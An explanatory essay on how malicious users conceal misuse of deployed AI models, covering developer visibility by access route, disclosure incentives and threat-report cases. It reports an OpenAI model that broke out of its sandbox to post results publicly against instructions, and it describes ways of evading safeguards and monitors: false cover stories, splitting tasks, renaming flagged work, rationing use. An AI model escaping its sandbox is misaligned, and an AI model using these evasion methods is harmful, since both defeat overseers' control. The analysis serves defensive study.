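# Concealment of dangerous discoveries by malicious users of deployed AI models

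## What users can discover in a released model, and what its developer can see

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that built it can use. They can use it through an app or a programming interface that connects it to other software, or download it and run it themselves. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test their models before release and train them to refuse harmful requests. They also run safety classifiers, automatic filters that flag or block seemingly harmful requests and answers. Users still find ways to get help with harmful acts, such as breaking into computer networks or running a fraud.

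A misuse capability is something harmful that a model can be brought to do or help with, whether or not the developer knows about it. A finder is a person or group that learns of one by using the model. Researchers and hobbyists often disclose what they find, meaning that they tell the developer or the public. A finder who means to profit from the discovery has reasons to keep it secret, in which case the developer learns of it only if somebody catches the misuse. Such secrecy matters for AI safety in general, since developers release models partly because they expect to learn from what users do with them.

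### What testing before release misses

Tests are tiny next to the use that follows them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. The difference in scale matters because models answer with some randomness: the same request may draw a refusal nearly every time and usable instructions once in a while. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

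1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a failure, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A million queries in real use have a 63% chance of triggering it at least once, and ten million almost certainly will.

Developers can partly make up for this by extrapolating. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these top values grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises. Their misuse forecasts used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, and 86% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the simulated adversaries in the misuse experiments did not adapt, whereas a determined finder changes approach after each refusal.

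The usual tests have other faults besides their size. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, lists three: the tests cover too few kinds of use, their prompts do not resemble ordinary traffic, and models can often tell that they are being tested. An automatic detector classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests, and 5.38% of real conversations.

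The remedy in that study is to take real conversations with an earlier model, keep everything up to one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, this method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. It is much less useful for rare dangers. Williams and colleagues concede that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Old conversations also contain only what users thought to ask the old model, which may not bring out what a new one can do. The main experiments used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and everything sent through the API, which is probably where to look for users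 with something to hide.

### The argument for iterative deployment

A developer can release models in steps and learn from real use what testing missed. OpenAI has defended this approach, called iterative deployment, for years. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company said it had spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 before release, but "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse the technology. It said it would therefore release new systems gradually to a widening group of people, watch what they did, and build safeguards against "the real ways people misuse our systems".

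The argument is roughly that millions of users try far more things than a few testers can, so some of them will find misuse capabilities that the testers missed. The developer would then see this and strengthen its safeguards, making the next model safer. The argument also requires AI to improve in fairly small steps, so that lessons from the current system carry over to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes this premise explicit. If a very dangerous capability arrived in one jump, the developer would have no milder version to learn from.

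OpenAI restated the case in July 2026, writing in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Its staff had been trying out a model that works on its own for long periods. In one instance, the model was instructed to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from this and similar failures, and restored limited access. The example fits the argument, but the users were OpenAI's own staff, who were working under observation and had no motive to hide what the model had done.

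When the finder is a member of the general public, the argument depends on two conditions. The finder must disclose the misuse capability, or someone must detect its use. The information must then reach somebody who can act on it by banning the user, adjusting a classifier or retraining the model. A cloud company's reviewers, for example, may spot an abusive customer without the model's developer learning what the customer had found. Only actual cases can show how often both conditions hold, but a good deal depends on how the finder reached the model.

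### What the developer sees, by type of access

A developer has the fullest view of its own app, where no other company stands between the developer and the account. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps both the requests and the answers from its consumer plans. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators review activity that looks concerning and ban the accounts behind it.

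Businesses and programmers use the programming interface, or API, to build a model into their own software. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Anthropic's default is unclear, because its *API and data retention* commits to not keeping conversation content by default, except for its strongest models, but also labels 30-day retention the "standard" setting. Either developer can cut off a customer, but it may not know who is sending the requests. Software gains access with an API key, a secret code that also bills the use to the key's owner, and a request may come from one of the owner's own customers or from someone who stole the key. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal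 behaviour.

Many businesses instead rent models through a cloud company, and the records often stay with that company. Amazon Bedrock, run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from many developers. For Claude models released before Claude Fable 5, AWS does not retain prompts and answers, according to its *Data retention*. For Fable 5 and its successors, AWS keeps them for up to 30 days, and AWS, not Anthropic, carries out any human review. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS does not share the stored content with the developers, and it can suspend a customer's access itself.

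For a short time, Anthropic could see more of how Bedrock customers used its model. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, these customers had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Model developers had never seen this data under the earlier arrangement. Some customers called the change a deal-breaker, and AWS now keeps the review inside its own systems.

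Other cloud providers divide the work differently, and some use more than one arrangement. Under Microsoft's 2025 documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, only authorised Microsoft employees could read flagged prompts, but Anthropic processes the data for Claude on Microsoft's platform. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. Who can see a finder at work therefore depends on the particular cloud service, and a developer may have a clear view of one customer and almost none of another using the same model.

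Zero data retention further limits what the developer can see. Under this arrangement, which requires the developer's approval, the provider does not store requests and answers once it has returned the answer. Classifiers still check traffic as it passes, and Anthropic keeps their results to enforce its rules. If its automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the content for up to two years. But without stored records of other sessions, investigators cannot go back and search them for misuse that no alarm flagged, a practice called threat hunting.

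That loss matters most for the more careful users who make such discoveries. Some misuse can be detected only across many requests, but OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers look at one interaction at a time, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic gives espionage and data-extortion campaigns as examples of such misuse, and since 9 June 2026 it has therefore required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, which it calls "covered models". Its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged the content, and a log records each access.

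Banks, hospitals and law firms found this hard to accept, and both developers have been working on compromises. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across a customer's interactions but gives OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem, not the text. Anthropic announced a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff then investigate. This design seems sensible for a bank with a rogue employee or a stolen key. It would help much less if the customer were the one misusing the model, so the developer's choice of which customers to approve matters a good deal. During the transition, eligible customers can use some covered models with no retention, although Anthropic reserves the right in *Covered Models* to withdraw this option in response to misuse. OpenAI can also remove a model from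 zero retention for a particular customer to investigate severe risks, but it promises the customer written notice first.

A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, often without permission, and hides who the end user is. The developer stores whatever the reseller's type of account allows, so it may have a complete conversation without knowing who the user was. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that investigators traced to a relay, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If the developer bans a reseller's account, the people using it can move to another.

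When a user downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs it on a private computer, the developer cannot see how it is used. The user sends no requests to anyone, so there is no log to search and no account to ban. OpenAI's 2023 argument assumed that the developer hosts the model. OpenAI offered its most capable models through its own services and API, and said this let it monitor misuse and act on it. Users can also alter downloaded weights by further training, and OpenAI accepts that a developer should consider what malicious parties could do with this ability before it shares a model widely. If a user rents such a model from a cloud company, that company can observe its use but does not necessarily keep a record. AWS, for example, exempts OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models from the storage rule that it applies to OpenAI's other models.

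### Threat reports and how developers choose their cases

Most of what the public knows about malicious finders comes from threat reports, in which a developer describes misuse that it detected and stopped. OpenAI had been publishing these reports for two years when its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) appeared in February 2026. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, and its September 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A typical case study describes who the users appeared to be, what they did with the model and how the developer responded. Anthropic gets leads from its own alarms, its enforcement team, partners who share intelligence and public sources.

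The reports contain only selected cases, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Frauds that resemble last year's are unlikely to appear, however many there are. A rise in the number of cases from one report to the next might reflect more misuse, better detection or a longer report.

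Developers also choose which subjects to discuss and how much detail to give. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of biological research, which the company believed were the first evidence of this kind that a private firm had published about its own platform. The lack of earlier published cases is therefore poor evidence that nobody had tried to use models this way. Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries and specific agents involved, saying that the people were working scientists whom exposure could harm, so outsiders have little means of checking its judgement that the work was dangerous.

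A single company's report may also cover only part of an operation. OpenAI found that malicious users combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different stages of their work. Its investigators can read the requests sent to OpenAI's models, but they depend on other companies or on traces the users left in public to learn about the rest of the operation.

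## Why malicious finders keep quiet while researchers publish

A finder who wants to keep a misuse capability secret may have to hide it from the model and its filters, which may refuse to help; from the developer's investigators, who can ban the account; and from the outside world, including the police and rival criminals who would copy the method. Hiding it from one does not mean hiding it from the others. A hobbyist may lie to a chatbot and then post the conversation publicly, and a criminal who sells malware has to let customers know that it exists.

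### Hiding from the model, the investigators and the outside world

Malicious users often give a model an innocent explanation of their work so that it will help them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist, labelled GTG-2002 by the company, who used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The extortionist gave Claude a file of standing instructions that falsely described the user as an authorised security tester working for companies with support contracts. This story was plausible because real security testers make many of the same requests.

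Other users break a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces or change the wording. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an Iranian actor who was building malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the overtly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well when the actor split the work into smaller tasks in later sessions. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking propagandist had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their politics. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the user gave the weighting a neutral name and continued.

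Some malicious users don't bother to hide their intent. A person in rural Bangladesh who used Claude to mass-produce false political stories named the program "fake_news_3.py". In its discussion of biological research, Anthropic argues that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, since more capable ones can get help through requests that look beneficial. That seems right, but the published cases are a poor test of it because Anthropic is least likely to catch users whose requests all look innocent.

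Investigators can look beyond a single request, for example at where an account connects from and what else it has done. According to Anthropic, people running influence operations have responded by using virtual private networks (VPNs) to disguise their location, intermediaries to mask their network address, foreign phone numbers and frequent changes of account. The Bangladeshi operator went through 29 accounts.

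These precautions can fail because users of any hosted model get better help when they tell it more, and if the developer keeps the conversation, its investigators may be able to read whatever the users said. Three Iranian propaganda operations used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around Anthropic's block on access from Iran. Their operators then asked Claude for ministerial plans and official documents, and it is hard to get a useful plan for a ministry without naming it. They repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institutions they worked for and what their jobs were, which helped Anthropic identify the institutions.

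Secrecy keeps a method from people who would fix the weakness it exploits or use the method themselves, and it protects the user from arrest. But many malicious users need to reveal something to outsiders, such as clients. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, and Anthropic found that the company was selling access to clients. The company publicly presented the platform as a business fighting disinformation, while its own documents described a "military-grade" system for political operations.

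### What different finders get from disclosure

The motives of people who publish are fairly well documented, at least for the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews, held in December 2022 and January 2023, with 28 people who were attacking language models and sharing the results online. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many were also worried about harm and wanted to show that the safeguards were weak. One wanted people to stop thinking that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had the technology under control.

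They also hoped for rewards from other people. Some already attacked models for a living, and another gave the "banal answer" that "I want somebody to hire me to do this". Many mentioned the credit they got for adding something to the discussion, and one had written a post about ChatGPT that reached roughly 100,000 people. Only one of the 28 described negative feedback for publishing, and that had happened once.

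A finder can satisfy curiosity in private, but has to tell somebody to get credit, a job offer or a change in the model. These people also had little to lose by publishing. Most of those who did not attack models professionally spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and developers updated the models so often that a prompt that worked one day might fail the next.

The interviews can't show what share of all finders publish, because Inie and colleagues recruited the people most active in online discussions. They also treated open sharing and the absence of malice as part of the activity they were studying. The participants said they had no interest in crime, though the researchers acknowledged that anyone with such an interest was unlikely to admit it.

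Hobbyists shared their finds publicly. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts (texts that get a model past its restrictions), found that Discord and Reddit carried between 62% and 100% of the prompts shared from December 2022 to August 2023, though websites that collect prompts were becoming more important. Most of the sharers appeared to be amateurs, but 28 accounts had collected jailbreaks for more than 100 days and had spread an average of nine each. Such posts reach the developer even if nobody files a report, but they also reach criminals.

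Most of the incentives that lead researchers to publish give criminals reason to keep quiet. Telling the developer about a discovery ends the income from it, and a full explanation of how the method works may amount to a confession. Public credit under a real name would hurt a criminal. Some companies pay bounties for reports of security flaws, but a bounty would have to make up for all of this. A reputation under an alias can still be valuable, because criminals buy from and work with people they have heard of.

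A state intelligence service has even less use for a bounty or public credit. If it discloses a method, it may lose a source of intelligence and show its targets how it has been watching them. It has reason to share the method with its own staff but hide it from the model's developer. Anthropic found that a local Chinese state security bureau, which used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents, had turned its routine into a manual on using AI. The manual included a prompt instructing Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state.

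### A simple model of when disclosure pays

A small calculation can illustrate the difference between these finders, using assumed numbers rather than estimates of what anyone earns.

Suppose a find earns its owner *v* a week until the developer closes it. If the finder keeps it secret, there is a probability *h* each week that the developer closes it anyway, perhaps because a classifier catches it, somebody else reports it or a new model replaces the old one. If the finder discloses it, the weekly probability rises to *g*. With a constant weekly risk of *h*, the find lasts 1/*h* weeks on average, so it earns *v*/*h* in total if the finder keeps quiet. Disclosure brings *v*/*g* plus a reward *R*, which could be money, a job or the value of being well known. It pays only if

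*R* > *v*(1/*h* − 1/*g*).

Suppose a criminal earns $5,000 a week from a find, with *h* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.5. If the criminal keeps the find secret, it lasts 20 weeks on average and earns $100,000. If the criminal discloses it, it lasts two weeks on average and earns $10,000, so the reward for disclosure would have to exceed $90,000. A researcher who earns nothing from misuse has *v* = 0, so any reward is enough.

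On these assumptions, a developer could make disclosure more attractive by paying more or by detecting misuse sooner. If *h* rose from 0.05 to 0.25, the secret would last only four weeks and the threshold would fall to $10,000. Earlier detection is probably cheaper, since offering $90,000 to everyone with a profitable jailbreak would also encourage people to look for jailbreaks.

The calculation leaves out punishment. If coming forward makes a criminal more likely to go to prison, the reward must also compensate for that risk, and for serious crimes no plausible sum would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the criminal can't replace the method. A criminal who could find an equally good one for $1,000 would lose at most about $1,000 by disclosing the first, however much it was earning.

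The harder it is to find another method, the more reason an attacker has to hide one that works. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, a study of attacks on ordinary software, treats the attacker as someone with limited resources who weighs the effort of developing a new attack against the expected reward. Such an attacker has good reason to stick with a method that works. In 2022, hobbyists could usually find another jailbreak the same day. As developers strengthen their safeguards, finding a working method should take longer, which may reduce the number of finds but make the remaining finders more secretive.

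### Using a find without losing it

The risk of detection also depends on how heavily the finder uses the model. Suppose the finder uses it *x* times a week and earns the same amount each time, while the weekly risk of losing the find is *b* + *ax*². Here *b* is the background risk, which exists even if the finder does nothing, and *a* determines how quickly use adds to it. Total expected earnings are proportional to

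*x* / (*b* + *ax*²),

which is largest when *x* = √(*b*/*a*). At that point, half of the weekly risk comes from the background and half from the finder's own activity.

If each use earns $500, *b* = 0.02 and *a* = 0.0002, the best rate is ten uses a week, which brings in $5,000 a week for an average of 25 weeks, or $125,000. Twice as much use earns $10,000 a week but lasts an average of only ten weeks, for a total of $100,000. Half as much use lasts 40 weeks on average and also earns $100,000. Limiting use earns more here only because the risk rises faster than use. If the risk were *b* + *ax*, total earnings would keep rising with *x*, and the finder would do best to use the model as much as possible.

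How quickly a finder's risk of detection rises with use depends on how the developer looks for misuse. If a classifier checks one exchange at a time, each request has a small chance of raising an alarm, so the risk rises roughly in proportion to use. The risk can rise faster if investigators compare sessions, because ten sessions contain 45 pairs that might reveal a connection, while twenty contain 190. This kind of monitoring gives a careful criminal a reason to limit use, but a finder whose account has zero data retention largely escapes it. A finder can also avoid some of it by dividing the work among several accounts, if the developer can't link them.

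If the developer replaces its models more often, so that the background risk *b* rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the finder's best rate of use doubles to twenty a week. Using the find faster makes sense because it will soon be gone anyway. The finder's total earnings still fall by half, to $62,500, so frequent updates remain worthwhile for the developer.

There is little evidence that malicious users ration themselves in this way. GTG-2002 attacked 17 organisations in a month, and personas on one network of fake dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. But threat reports cover only users who were caught, and someone who made ten careful requests a week would be much less likely to appear in one.

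### Stealth, persistence and the value of waiting

Axelrod and Iliev (2014) studied a similar problem in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They asked when a state or other attacker should use a secret way into a rival's computers, given that using it may reveal it. They compared this to deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. It may be worth saving the agent for an important occasion, but the enemy may find out about the agent before then.

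Their model describes such a resource by two probabilities. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker leaves it alone. The attacker knows what is at stake today but knows only the odds of what will be at stake later, and so chooses a threshold *T* and uses the resource whenever the stakes *s* are at least that high. If *G*(*T*) is the average gain from each use and *w* is the discount on gains one period later, the resource is worth

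*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *w*(*P* − *S*)].

With a low threshold, the attacker uses the resource more often but gains less on average each time and has more chances of losing it. Axelrod and Iliev illustrated this with an example in which the roll of a die sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6, *w* is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence. When persistence is only 0.1, the attacker should use the resource whatever the die shows, since it will probably be useless next year. When persistence is 1, the attacker should wait for a 4 or higher.

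Stealth has the opposite effect. With persistence fixed at 0.8, an attacker whose stealth is 0.1 should wait for at least a 3. If stealth is also 0.8, using the resource adds no risk, so the attacker has no reason to wait. Waiting makes the most sense when use is likely to expose the resource, when the resource would otherwise last, and when rare occasions matter far more than the rest.

Axelrod and Iliev thought that the last condition separates states from criminals. A war or a diplomatic crisis can make one year far more important to a state than the others. For a thief with stolen credit card details, every week matters about equally, so the best policy is to use the details "as soon and as long as possible". The weekly income in the simple model above is that of such a criminal.

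Misuse capabilities in hosted models probably have low persistence. Developers retrain their models, adjust the classifiers and withdraw old versions, and millions of other users may stumble on the same weakness. Even a state service therefore has reason to use such a capability soon. But a developer cannot take back downloaded weights, so persistence and stealth are both close to 1 as far as the developer is concerned. The finder can use the model freely, although a victim or the police may still notice what it is used for.

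The model also suggests how honest finders affect dishonest ones. Axelrod and Iliev considered the market for zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. When more people search for flaws, somebody is more likely to rediscover a secret one, which lowers its persistence and its price and encourages the owner to use it sooner. Hobbyists who post jailbreaks should have much the same effect on criminals who hoard them. But buyers may pay more for a secret than the maker does. At the time, software companies offered bounties, but most of the trade was in a grey market where the most valuable zero-days reportedly fetched more than $100,000.

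In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin objected that the stakes in this model are poorly defined and hard to measure. In a tense political climate, officials may regard every situation as high-stakes. They also said the model leaves out the losses that follow discovery, such as the damage to US-German relations from the alleged American hacking of the German chancellor's phone.

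In Paulson and Griffin's own version, the attacker chooses a date by comparing the gains with the losses that begin once the target finds out. If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, waiting has no benefit, so the attacker should act at once if the immediate gain plus the discounted value of everything that follows is positive, and otherwise never act. When they let the gains vary randomly over ten periods, the best date was usually the last period if the variations were small, and an early one if the variations were large.

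Adding losses to the model seems important for AI misuse, since the main difference between a researcher and a criminal may be what happens to them when people find out. But the objection about measurement also applies to Paulson and Griffin's model, because someone has to put a number on a diplomatic row or a prison sentence. Neither paper tested its model on more than a few historical cases, so both are better at showing which considerations matter than at predicting what a particular finder will do.

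### Malicious users who advertised

Some malicious users draw attention to themselves, which is odd if secrecy is so valuable. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a seller in the United Kingdom, GTG-5004, who used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller was active on the criminal forums Dread, CryptBB and Nulled from at least January 2025, and made a first offer on 17 January. The basic ransomware cost $400, a kit with tools for controlling infected machines cost $800, and a program for disguising malicious software from antivirus products cost $1,200.

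The seller marketed the products in fairly ordinary ways, with video demonstrations, posts labelled "[Brand New]", a website on the Tor anonymity network and an encrypted email address. The seller also said the products were for education and research only, a disclaimer very unlikely to have been meant for customers on a criminal forum.

The seller advertised the product and its price under an alias that could build up a reputation. The adverts did not need to mention that Claude could be brought to write working ransomware for somebody who apparently couldn't do so alone. Anthropic's account does not mention the seller telling customers about Claude or sharing the prompts. The seller had a good commercial reason to keep both secret, since a customer who knew how the ransomware was made might have tried to make some instead of paying $400.

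The simple model needs a small change to fit this case, because in it a quiet finder earns *v* a week. Somebody who sells tools and does not attack anyone would be safe keeping quiet, but would earn nothing until customers knew about the tools. The choice is harder for a criminal who already uses the find directly. With *v* = $5,000 and *h* = 0.05, advertising that doubled the weekly risk to 0.10 would have to bring in another $5,000 a week to break even. At GTG-5004's prices, that would mean selling five of the most expensive product or 13 of the cheapest every week. Anthropic does not report how many the seller sold.

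Another actor came closer to disclosing the method. On xss[.]is, a Russian-speaking hacking forum, this person demonstrated a tool that used Claude to analyse stealer logs, which are files of data that malware collects from victims' computers. The tool connected Claude to the logs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to other software. It sorted the websites each victim had visited into categories, ranked the victim's interests by visit frequency and produced a behavioural profile.

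Anyone who saw the demonstration could learn that a model was useful for choosing victims, and a competent programmer could probably have built something similar. Anthropic does not describe an offer for sale, so the likely benefit was status among other hackers. Inie and colleagues' interviewees wanted much the same social credit, but from a different audience. A demonstration also need not include the code or the victims' data, so an actor can show off and still withhold what takes the most work to obtain.

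Teaching is another way to profit from a method. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic mentions an actor in an influence operation who was building a course on the workflow. A teacher has to reveal more than a seller of finished tools, and every student is another person who might expose the method. Teaching may still be worthwhile if the method is about to stop working or the fees exceed the income from using it.

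Anthropic links one intruder to GTG-50014, a set of data thieves and extortionists suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters group. The intruder claimed to have received bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. The payments supposedly came through HackerOne, a service that passes reports of security flaws to companies and handles the rewards. Anthropic describes them as legitimate payouts, but its only evidence is the intruder's claim.

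If the claim is true, the intruder disclosed two software flaws and kept quiet about the thefts. A bug report doesn't cover how its author used a model, so Anthropic would have learned nothing from either one. The payments are far below the $90,000 threshold, but a flaw may be worth little to a thief who has already taken the data. With *h* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.5, a $5,000 bounty is worth accepting once the flaw brings in less than about $278 a week. A thief can therefore use a flaw and then report it, and the company that pays may mistake the thief for an honest researcher.

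The same intruder also appeared to collect other people's bug reports to learn about particular targets.

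## Two espionage campaigns found in the developer's own records

Malicious users who make dangerous discoveries seldom report themselves, so a developer has to look for them in its own records. In 2025, Anthropic found two espionage campaigns this way and attributed both to Chinese actors. Investigators found one during a search, and an automatic alarm led them to the other.

### Detection from sign-up onwards

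Some checks happen before a user sends a prompt. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defences against fraudulent account creation, and Anthropic's August 2025 report gives an example. On 22 October 2024, a North Korean group created four accounts. The group was part of Contagious Interview, a campaign that uses fake job offers and coding tests to get malware onto software developers' computers. The group used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic's automated system immediately banned two of the accounts, before either had sent a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two without using them.

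A developer can hardly act earlier than this, but the check depends on recognising the user. The same group could have got in from new addresses, and may have done so later. The wider campaign continued anyway, and outside researchers have counted more than 140 victims.

Safety classifiers check the traffic once a user starts sending requests. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, and several can run at once, each checking for one kind of harm. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to make malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer. Anthropic can also warn the user or close the account.

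Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarisation to detect misuse that shows only across many requests. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses an account's summaries together. The method can detect misuse that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic found that its monitor for computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although the monitor's instructions did not mention them.

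Finding patterns across many accounts requires another tool. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups conversations by subject so that staff do not have to read them one by one. A model first notes attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Clio converts the topic descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the descriptions have similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the conversations into clusters around a set number of central points. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary, and Clio arranges the thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings. An analyst might open "Writing", notice a large cluster about mass-producing text for search engines, and refer it for review.

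In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, cheap enough to repeat often.

For general research, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations and removes any whose summaries contain private information. Safety runs skip both steps, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also found several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

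Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check the classifiers. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they wrongly flagged some programming questions about security or networking. An attacker who poses as a security tester resembles the programmers who ask such questions, so a stricter classifier would also obstruct more legitimate work.

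Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and that it cannot establish what a user intends or prove that some kind of misuse is absent. Clio also leaves out certain customers with zero data retention.

Even so, Clio led Anthropic to a single Russian-speaking malware developer. The developer knew Windows internals well but relied heavily on Claude to write the code, using the Claude app, the API and Claude Code. The malware posed as Zoom or cryptocurrency trading software. Anthropic doesn't explain how one developer stood out, but someone who repeats similar work produces many similar conversations, and Clio's safety runs keep small clusters.

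Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. They were uploaded from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a sign that the malware might already be in use. Some uploads may have come from the developer testing whether antivirus products recognised it. Banning the developer later could not recall the code, because it had already left Anthropic's systems. The report does not state how long after the uploads Clio flagged the developer.

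Threat hunting is the least automated of these methods. Investigators compare an account's activity with normal use to find anomalies such as sudden spikes. They also check outside reports against Anthropic's records and watch social media, messaging channels and hacker forums. In its March 2025 report, Anthropic called this work a "safety net" for harms that its standard detection had missed. For example, investigators used public reporting to find North Koreans who were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities, then found more of the accounts through private exchanges with partners.

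### Nine months against Vietnamese targets

Threat hunting also uncovered a Chinese-speaking actor who had used Claude in a nine-month campaign against important Vietnamese organisations. Anthropic believes the actor broke into major telecommunications providers, government databases and systems for managing agriculture, probably to collect intelligence.

The actor had discovered that Claude could help with almost every part of an intrusion. Anthropic found that Claude assisted with 12 of the 14 categories, called tactics, in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, from researching a target to stealing its data. Claude wrote tools for scanning Vietnamese networks, helped to crack passwords, interpreted the results of reconnaissance and advised on how to move from one machine to another. The count shows how varied the help was, but it is weak evidence of how much the help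 mattered, since a single question in a category may count as much as weeks of work. The actor was already skilled with Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, and might have managed many of these tasks without Claude.

Anthropic says much less about what the actor hid. Claude helped set up chains of proxies, which relay traffic through other computers, so the actor was presumably hiding the origin of the attacks from the victims. The report mentions no cover story told to Claude and no refusals by Claude. The actor mostly wrote in Chinese and asked Claude to do the same. Anthropic used this, the choice of targets, and the style of the operation to link the actor to China.

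Anthropic found the Vietnam actor through what it calls "ad hoc threat hunting", but does not say what prompted the search. Apparently it found GTG-2002, the extortionist with 17 victims, the same way. If so, Anthropic's routine alarms did not lead it to two of the most serious cases in its August 2025 report. The company later added systems to detect activity like the Vietnam actor's and shared intelligence with the authorities.

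The report gives no dates for the campaign's start, end or discovery. Since it came out in August 2025, a nine-month campaign must have begun by about the end of November 2024. But the nine months may include work the actor did without Claude, or time when Anthropic was already watching, so this period is not the same as the detection lag, the time from the first misuse to the developer's first awareness of it.

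### GTG-1002 and its attack framework

Anthropic detected the group GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes it as a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

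The group had built a program that used Claude Code to carry out most of an attack. A human operator entered a target. The program divided the intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, which could operate ordinary security tools through the Model Context Protocol. It tracked progress, combined the results and selected the next jobs. It paused at certain points for human input. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing a way to exploit it, and the operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack.

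Anthropic estimated from the number and timing of the requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter public summary, it put the human contribution at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. These figures seem to leave out the human work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that work the hardest part of the system. He also estimated there that the operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

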